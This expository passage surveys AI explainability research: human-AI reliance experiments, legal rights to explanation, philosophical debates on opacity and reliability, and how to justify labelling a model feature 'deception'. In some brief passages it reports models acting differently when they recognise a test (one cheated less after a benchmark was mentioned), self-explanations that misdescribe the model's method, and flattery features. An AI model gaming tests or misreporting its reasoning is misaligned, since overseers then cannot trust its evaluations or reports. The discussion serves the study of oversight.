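Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a reasonable-sounding argument for every possible answer, so the AI's wrong recommendations came with one too. The researchers also tried presenting the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. On the logic questions, 63% of the people who got these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, even though the explanations did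 not measurably improve their answers.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, showing highlights for its recommended answer raised accuracy by 5% over showing its confidence alone. Most people could judge these particular reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after noticing its obvious mistakes. An explanation may therefore do less harm when people know enough to recognise an error.

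### Looking for a false cue

Explanations might be more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for deciding whether to accept a single answer. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to make the first kind of decision. The participants examined dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on an irrelevant cue that the researchers had planted in the training images. The paper's examples of such cues include a small text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as flawed only if adding the cue to other images made it switch to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

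Some participants saw only the models' predictions, and the others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. One kind highlighted influential pixels. Another scored how much the prediction depended on a concept that the user names, and a third showed influential training images. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues and did not warn the other. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

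| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3. This helped somewhat, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so people became less enthusiastic without rejecting the model. The training images also lowered the sound model's rating to 3, so they did not help people tell the two models apart.

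Participants rejected the flawed model only when they had both a warning and concept scores. Users have to choose which concept to score, so the scores can confirm a suspicion about a tag but will not lead someone to a tag they have never thought of. In separate measurements without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that pixel highlights often marked a visible cue even when the model was not using it, much like the saliency maps that failed the test with random weights.

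### A meta-analysis of human–AI teams

A single experiment's result can depend on an unusual task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI.

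Whether the AI explained its recommendations made no significant difference, and neither did showing its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers shift their attention to other factors. One is which partner is better at the task:

| Who was better alone | Combination compared with the better partner |
|---|---|
| People | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

In one study, the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, and people working with the AI scored 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, and people working with the AI scored 69%, which is worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where people would do best to follow the AI without checking it, at least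 if accuracy is all that matters. Whether reliability can replace explanation in this way is a philosophical question.

The result for explanations averages very different experiments. An explanation might help with one type of AI and do harm with another, but Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to test this. Most of the experiments involved choosing between fixed options, and all of them predate the reasoning text that many language models now produce.

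### Explanations from language models

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, which is easier to follow than highlighted words, but the prose may not describe how the model reached the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried the 1 in an addition problem when it had used a different method. A user who finds no mistakes in such an explanation has checked an argument for the answer, which is useful, but may not have checked the process that produced it.

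People may also respond to how an explanation sounds. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which long or visually appealing explanations increased trust, and people often judged explanations by how plausible they seemed. To separate the effect of tone from that of reasoning quality, the researchers showed participants a model's moral judgements about pictured scenarios and its chain of thought. They put errors into the reasoning and varied how confident it sounded. If trust depends on the quality of the reasoning, the errors should reduce trust regardless of tone.

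Giving people something to check seems more promising than giving them more text. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* summarises experiments suggesting that access to sources can help people identify a language model's wrong answers. But citations can also increase trust in an answer even when the source gives it little support. Making people think before they accept an answer may also reduce overreliance, but many users may not want to make the effort.

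The most encouraging recent result comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested an AI that combines several kinds of data. Explanations in ordinary language increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each kind of data. The explanations caused no measurable drop in how often people overruled wrong advice. This differs from what Bansal and colleagues found, but the gain is only two to four more good decisions in every hundred, and the experiment could have missed a small drop. Giving separate recommendations did make people less likely to overrule wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* concludes from its own experiments that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

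### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

The strongest evidence that people can learn from a model's internals comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero uses and human players do not. They searched its activations for directions that represent concepts, without specifying the concepts in advance. They kept those that seemed new and that another AI could learn from examples.

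Four grandmasters first solved chess positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and finally solved new ones. They did better after the training than before. Few experiments on explanation measure learning this directly. The participants were also already among the world's best players, so they had little left to learn from ordinary teaching.

Four grandmasters are too few to show how well the method would work for other people. Comparing scores before and after training also can't distinguish learning a concept from getting used to the type of puzzle. It is unclear what the grandmasters understood, since they learned from positions rather than verbal explanations. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that their comments suggested some explicit understanding, but that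 it is hard to tell how complete it was.

The same article points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would want to explain their methods to colleagues, not just apply them successfully. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, thinks computers will probably soon find solutions that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" because he sees the goal of physics as understanding everything from first principles. He hopes other tools, perhaps including AI, will break such solutions into parts people can follow.

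### The legal right to an explanation

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Austrian courts wanted to know what that requires.

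The Court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. A suitable explanation might tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

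*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may add little to the GDPR.

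Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date of the AI Act. A law passed in July postponed other parts of the Act, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it did not change any dates it didn't specifically address. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the rules for classifying the relevant systems as high-risk, including those used in employment and education, apply only from 2 December 2027, so the Article 86 right may be hard to use until then.

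### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

Supporters of these rights expect explanations to help people challenge unfair or wrong decisions. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that consumers cannot do so without insight into why an algorithm reached its decision. That is plausible, but the experiments above do not test it, because their participants were deciding whether to accept advice or recommend a model, not contesting decisions about their own lives.

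Explanations could be more useful to a rejected applicant than to these participants, because the applicant has a reason to look for mistakes and knows facts that the model may have wrong. If the explanation mentions three missed payments and the applicant has never missed one, the error is obvious. People could often recognise the AI's mistakes with the book reviews, which also suggests that relevant knowledge helps.

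Other findings are less encouraging. An applicant is unlikely to discover that a model relies on an irrelevant cue if even people with machine learning experience seldom reject such a model without a warning. A convincing explanation might also persuade some people to accept a wrong decision they would otherwise have challenged. To test this, researchers could give people right and wrong decisions, with and without explanations, and record which ones they challenge. Explanations would help only if they increased challenges to wrong decisions more than to right ones.

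The Court's suggestion of describing how different data would change the result is practical because a company can do this by rerunning the model with changed data, without knowing anything about its internals or relying on Shapley values. But applicants learn from such an explanation only what would have led to a different decision. "You would have been approved with €5,000 more income" can be true even if it is unfair to require that income.

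## Philosophical arguments about explaining learned systems

Philosophers have argued about whether anyone needs to understand a system that has proved reliable, and about what makes it correct to label an activation "deception". Experiments can show whether explanations improve people's decisions, but they can't settle either question. Much of the debate began well before language models existed, with computer simulations whose calculations were too long for anyone to follow.

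### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that justify the result. A process is essentially opaque to people if human limits prevent them from ever knowing all these steps.

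Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that people can fail to know the steps of a computation for two reasons. The steps may be inaccessible, for instance because a computer discards them too quickly, or there may be too many to check. With language models, the main problem is the number of steps, since developers can record every activation but nobody could check them all.

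Opacity depends on the person as well as the process. A short program that prints "hello world" would be opaque to most people, but not to someone who knows the processor's circuits. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity also comes in degrees. This fits language models, where researchers can explain induction much better than most other behaviours.

People also live with opaque processes outside computers. The blog Crooked Timber (2026) mentions our own brains, many of whose processes are inaccessible to us even when we know the inputs and outputs. Humphreys thinks computers have added something new. Since the 1940s, they have carried out part of the reasoning that leads from a scientific theory to its applications, and no person or group can reproduce that part.

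Julian Newman blames opacity on poor software engineering, arguing that well-designed programs consist of modules that people can check one at a time. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides details that programmers don't need. Newman's remedy is not available for a trained network, since nobody designed it in modules, and researchers who look for circuits are trying to find out whether it has any.

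In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) considers both Humphreys's definition and Durán and Formanek's version too narrow. The modular addition network shows one thing they could miss. A person with a calculator and a few months could check every multiplication the network performs for one sum and still not notice that it adds by rotating points around a circle. One could reply that the rotation is a relevant element, but then the definition needs to specify which elements are relevant, and this is what interpretability researchers are trying to discover.

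Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) separates three things a person can know about a computation: the algorithm, how programmers implemented it in code, and what happened in a particular run, including the data and hardware. Scientists usually know a simulation's algorithm, because they chose it, but cannot follow the run. A language model's developers wrote the code and can record everything that happens in a run, but they do not know the algorithm that training produced.

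Someone who knew the algorithm would still need the other two kinds of knowledge. A model's reply may depend on a random choice between tokens or on an instruction that the user never sees, so they would need the record of a particular run to explain why its reply went wrong.

### Reliability without explanation

Medicine provides the best-known argument that people can do without explanations. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. His argument runs roughly as follows:

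1. Doctors may use a treatment that has worked in careful trials, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. Medical theories about how treatments work have often been wrong, so a plausible mechanism is weaker evidence than a good trial.
3. Researchers can test the accuracy of an AI model in a similar way.
4. Therefore, doctors may use an accurate model that nobody can explain, and should not accept a less accurate one just because it is easier to explain.

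Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) supports this with a different argument. People often want explanations to justify decisions or prevent discrimination, and Krishnan argues that there are other ways to achieve these aims. For example, a regulator can look for discrimination by comparing a bank's decisions across groups of applicants.

Durán and Formanek connect the argument to a general theory of knowledge called reliabilism. According to reliabilists, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. People are justified in trusting their eyesight, for instance, without knowing anything about the retina. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, applies this to simulations. Since nobody can survey the calculation, evidence of its reliability has to come from outside,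 and they name four sources:

- **Verification and validation**: checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match the world.
- **Robustness analysis**: testing whether the results survive changes to the model.
- **A history of successes and failures** with similar simulations.
- **Expert knowledge.**

They suggest that much of this extends to other uses of computers, if there are suitable ways to establish reliability. Some of the support is weaker for language models. A climate simulation starts from physical equations that experts understand and have good reasons to believe. Experts can assess a language model's training data and design, but the model starts from random numbers rather than from equations like these.

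The main reply to London is that a model's track record is weak evidence of how it will perform in new conditions. The science magazine Nautilus describes a model that learned rules for treating pneumonia from hospital records. One rule was to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, where they did so well that they looked low-risk in the records. The rule was accurate on those records, but following it would have been dangerous because the patients would no longer have received the extra care.

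Doctors found the problem by reading the rules. London could correctly reply that a trial of the model in use would also have exposed it, but that trial would have put patients at risk to find a problem that was already visible in the rules.

A second reply applies to systems that react to being tested. Aspirin works the same way in a trial as it does at home, but some language models behave differently when they recognise a test. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated much less often after a prompt mentioned a benchmark. Even a large number of tests may be poor evidence of how such a model behaves in use.

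Even a perfect record in realistic tests can't rule out rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses could still produce 30,000 failures, which would be acceptable if they were spelling mistakes but not if they were acts of sabotage.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that a model is like an oracle if it predicts without explaining. People can believe an oracle only for reasons unrelated to the content of its answer, such as its past success. Interpretability researchers want reasons that come from how the model arrived at the answer.

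A reliabilist can rightly respond that researchers also need grounds for trusting the probe or lens that supplies such reasons, and that those grounds are largely its record on controls and on models with known secrets. Interpretability therefore adds a second source of evidence, with its own track record, rather than removing the need for track records. This is valuable if the two sources tend to fail in different situations. Barez and colleagues leave open whether people would still need to understand a model's mechanisms if they could guarantee its safety in some other way, which nobody can do yet.

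### Rudin's case for readable models

Suppose that people do need explanations. They can build a model that is readable from the start, or use an unreadable one and explain it afterwards. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) warns that explanations produced afterwards can be plausible and still misleading. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that people should avoid them when the stakes are high:

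1. A simpler model that serves as an explanation cannot agree with the original in every case. If it did, people could use the simpler model and discard the original.
2. Wherever the two disagree, the explanation is wrong about the original.
3. People should not base decisions about someone's health or freedom on explanations that are wrong in unknown cases.
4. For many of these decisions, a readable model can be about as accurate as an unreadable one.
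5. Therefore, organisations should use readable models for them.

If an explanation agrees with the original model for 90% of defendants, it gets the model's output wrong for one in ten. Even when the two agree, they may rely on different facts. Rudin contrasts COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, with a model made of three rules. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check every fact it uses.

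Rudin's argument is strong for decisions of this kind, where the data consist of a few meaningful facts such as age and previous offences. It is little help with language models, because nobody knows how to build a readable model with similar abilities. Sparse models are more readable, but they are much less capable.

Readability also depends on size. *Interpretability in ML* cites Lipton's point that a decision tree with a billion nodes can be as hard to understand as any network. And a readable model is safe only if somebody with the right knowledge reads it. The pneumonia rule would have looked reasonable to someone who did not know that asthma is a risk.

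The first two steps of Rudin's argument also apply to some research on language models. Transcoders and sparse autoencoders are simpler substitutes for the original model and do not match it everywhere. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. Even if researchers find no mechanism for deception in a replacement model, the original may still contain one.

Will Fleisher defends imperfect explanations in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) by comparing them to idealisations in science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. This is false, but the law predicts the pressure in a car tyre well and helps people understand why the pressure rises when the tyre warms. An explanation of an AI model may similarly leave out details that make no difference to the question someone is asking.

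This shows that an explanation can be useful without being completely accurate. But physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, for instance at very high pressures, while users of an AI explanation seldom know when it fails. Fleisher's comparison does not answer this part of Rudin's objection. The comparison also does not justify using a saliency map that stays the same when researchers randomise the model's weights, because such a map is not a simplified description of that model.

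### The complex-systems critique

Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a network with broad abilities has a short description, because such a network contains so many particular facts about the world. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott base an argument about research priorities on a similar doubt in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts that influence each other in many weak ways. Scientists do not usually explain such systems part by part, just as meteorologists do not follow individual molecules.

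Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a short explanation of an advanced model must leave things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. The omitted details will tend to include unusual cases, where many of the risks lie. They conclude that research should start from large-scale patterns and that mechanistic interpretability deserves fewer resources.

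They also cite disappointing results. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performs a single task. The researchers found a group of components involved in the task, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour representation engineering, a method Hendrycks has worked on himself. It involves finding patterns across many neurons and using them to steer a model, for instance towards honesty. But it has the same weakness with unusual cases, because a pattern averaged over many examples leaves out exceptions just as a short description does. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

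The comparison with the weather also supports a less pessimistic conclusion. Forecasters ignore molecules, but their programs use physical laws to calculate how air moves between small regions. Many interpretability researchers hope to find a similar middle level of description in neural networks. The argument from size counts against explaining an entire model in one paragraph, but it still allows for a long explanation that people consult one part at a time, as doctors do with knowledge of the body.

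How much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". Someone who wants to make a model more polite can ignore many details that would matter for a guarantee that it never sabotages its developers. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases therefore matters most to people who want guarantees.

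### Explanatory optimism

Mechanistic interpretability requires some optimism about what people can understand, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to state how much. They suggest that a model may use "alien concepts", which influence its behaviour but which people could not understand with any amount of translation or teaching. The strong principle of explanatory optimism is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, while the weak principle is that they can understand most of it. This understanding may take a great deal of time, good explanations and aids such as external memory.

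The idea that any mind above some threshold might be able to understand any other comes from computing, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. But simulating a system is much easier than understanding it. A person with a calculator could perfectly simulate a neural network that does addition without knowing how the network works.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue for either principle. They call explanatory optimism a conjecture and ask others to define it precisely and then prove or refute it. For now, the conjecture is useful because it identifies an assumption that interpretability researchers rely on. If the weak principle is false, better tools will not be enough to make AI models understandable.

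They do argue that a network contains something to explain. A network that handles new inputs well must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities can be described more briefly than by listing all the data. But that description may still be very long, and a short one may be unreadable. They point out that a zip file does not obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file.

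Grandmasters learned some unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, which is a small reason for optimism. But the researchers had selected concepts that another AI could learn from examples, so we can't tell from this result how many concepts cannot be taught.

### A theory of learning

Simon and colleagues are optimistic for a different reason. They argue that a scientific theory of how neural networks learn is already emerging, and that complexity at the level of individual weights can hide simple regularities. For instance, the best size for each training step normally changes as networks get wider. Theorists worked out how to rescale training so that the best step size stays nearly the same, so engineers can find a good value on a small network and use it on a large one.

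There is evidence that different networks learn similar things. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of image models, although this finding depends on how researchers measure similarity. If the similarity is real, an explanation of one model may partly carry over to others, so researchers would not have to start again with every new release.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks large networks have no simple laws. It does not refute Hendrycks and Hiscott, because Simon and colleagues also reject the goal of describing everything. They point out that a map showing every detail of the world would be as large as the world and of little use. They compare their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they expect researchers to need all three. They also say their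 theory will be too low-level to determine what an activation means.

### When an activation deserves the label "deception"

Suppose a feature is active both when a model reads about fraud and when the model lies in a test, and a researcher labels the feature "deception". The feature may represent the topic of deception, a suspicion that the user is lying, or the model's own intention to deceive, and only the last would be a direct warning about the model.

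Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why a list of active concepts cannot settle this. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the model may represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers need to know the whole proposition, meaning a complete thought that can be true or false. They also need to know the model's attitude to it, such as whether it believes it or aims to make it true:

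| Type of content | Example |
|---|---|
| Concept | Deception |
| Proposition | The user has a false belief |
| Belief | The model takes it to be true that the user has a false belief |
| Goal | The model tries to give the user a false belief |
| Supposition | The model works out what would follow if the user had a false belief |

Philosophers have proposed two main grounds for assigning content to an internal state, which are what the state correlates with (information) and what it causes (use). Chalmers notes that neither seems sufficient alone, and many theories now combine them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a third condition, from Jacqueline Harding, that the state must be able to misrepresent. For instance, if researchers insert the activation for "French" while a model reads German, the model should tend to treat the text as French.

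For the imagined deception feature, these conditions suggest what a researcher would want to find before concluding that the model intends to deceive:

- The feature is inactive when the model summarises a crime novel or makes an honest mistake.
- Removing it stops the model from lying but leaves it able to write about liars.
- Adding it makes the model choose statements that will mislead the user, including in situations unlike those that suggested the label.

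Correlation with deceptive text meets none of these conditions. Interventions can also be ambiguous. If strengthening the feature makes the model write lies, the intervention may only have shifted the topic. The two "green" features show that activations with nearly the same description can have very different effects. A loose match between a model and a proposed thought process is also not enough, since any network can match any algorithm if researchers allow complicated enough mappings.

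The label researchers give a feature may not name anything the model represents. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people, and they called it "sycophancy". Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept. The feature may therefore reflect a tendency to flatter rather than a representation of flattery. The same could be true of a "deception" feature.

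A good example of a well-supported label comes from a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations to represent a black piece as white, the network's next moves fitted the altered board, so the network was using the information the probes had found. The researchers could check both the probes' readings and the network's moves because they knew the true position and the rules. Researchers have no similar record of what a language model intends, unless they planted the intention themselves.

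It can be hard to tell whether a model has a belief, even about a simple fact. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its output advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would do both, so it is unclear whether the edit changed a belief or only the answers to certain kinds of question.

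Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term goal, in which a system would list a model's most important beliefs and goals as they arise. A log of a chess game might show the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. Existing methods do only part of this. One experiment combined probes for names, countries and the connections between them to recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only for a few kinds of fact that the researchers had chosen in advance.

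Some philosophers object that AI models have no minds and therefore no beliefs or goals. Chalmers replies that researchers can use "belief" and "goal" in a weaker sense. A thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature, and people can predict what it will do without deciding whether it has a mind. This weaker sense is often enough for safety, since a model that systematically acts to mislead people is dangerous whether or not it has experiences.

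The content of a model's thoughts may depend on its surroundings as well as its activations. In a thought experiment, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a liquid called "water" looks and tastes like ours but is chemically different. A person there could be internally just like someone on Earth and still mean something different by "water". If so, even a perfect reading of a model's activations would not fully determine what its thoughts are about. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter information about the environment, or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". Such a description would probably be enough for most safety questions.

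### If AI agents do the explaining

A large model has too many parts for people to examine one by one, so AI agents now do much of the work of describing neurons and features and testing those descriptions. Barez and colleagues report that newer systems also explain whole circuits. If agents eventually explain an entire model and check one another's work, people may have a correct explanation that none of them has read.

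Humphreys uses the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the general problem of how people can evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. He distinguishes fully automated science from a hybrid form, in which machines do part of the work and results must still suit human readers. Interpretability has so far been hybrid. A description such as "ships" suits people, but it is less precise than a formula or a long list of conditions that an agent might use.

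Delegation is normal in science. No single physicist understands every part of a particle accelerator, but each part usually has somebody on the team who understands it and can answer questions about it. In a team of AI agents, there may be no such person. People could question the agents, but they would have to judge whether the answers were true.

Trust in the agents would therefore rest on their reliability, as in Durán and Formanek's account. People would check how often the agents' explanations had been right in cases with known answers, and whether different agents reached the same conclusions. This partly supports the argument from reliability, since people would no longer need to understand the model themselves. But the problem of new conditions would return, because agents with a good record on today's models might fail on a model that represents things differently.

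Barez and colleagues recommend that agents find, rank and explain features, while people set the goals, audit the results and decide what follows from them. One of their suggestions is that experts check a random sample, such as 5%. Random checks are good at finding common errors. If 2% of 10,000 explanations contain the same mistake, a sample of 500 will include about ten of them. Rare errors are another matter. If only ten explanations are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is

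0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. Experts can also read every explanation that mentions danger, but Barez and colleagues note that a feature with a harmless description may still contribute to deception. Other safeguards they suggest are repeating the analysis with different explainer models and planting misleading features to see whether the agents notice.

Mathematicians face a similar situation with very long proofs, but the program that checks a proof can be small enough for people to understand, even if they never read the proof itself. Interpretability has no equivalent because researchers do not agree on what makes an explanation correct. Compact proofs come closest, but so far they work only for small networks.

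Simon and colleagues consider the objection that developing a theory is pointless because AI will understand itself before people do. They expect progress to come from people and AI working together, and argue that people cannot oversee AI without a theory they can read. This is a good reason to want such a theory, but not a reason to expect one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that people can learn what machines discover if explanatory optimism is true, but may come to live in a world built on knowledge that no human has if it is false.

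The experiment that Barez and colleagues propose for measuring whether people grasp an explanation could also show how much people understand about a model when they delegate the study of it to AI agents. If the agents' report helps other AI agents predict the model's behaviour but does not help people do so, it contains information about the model that people have not understood.
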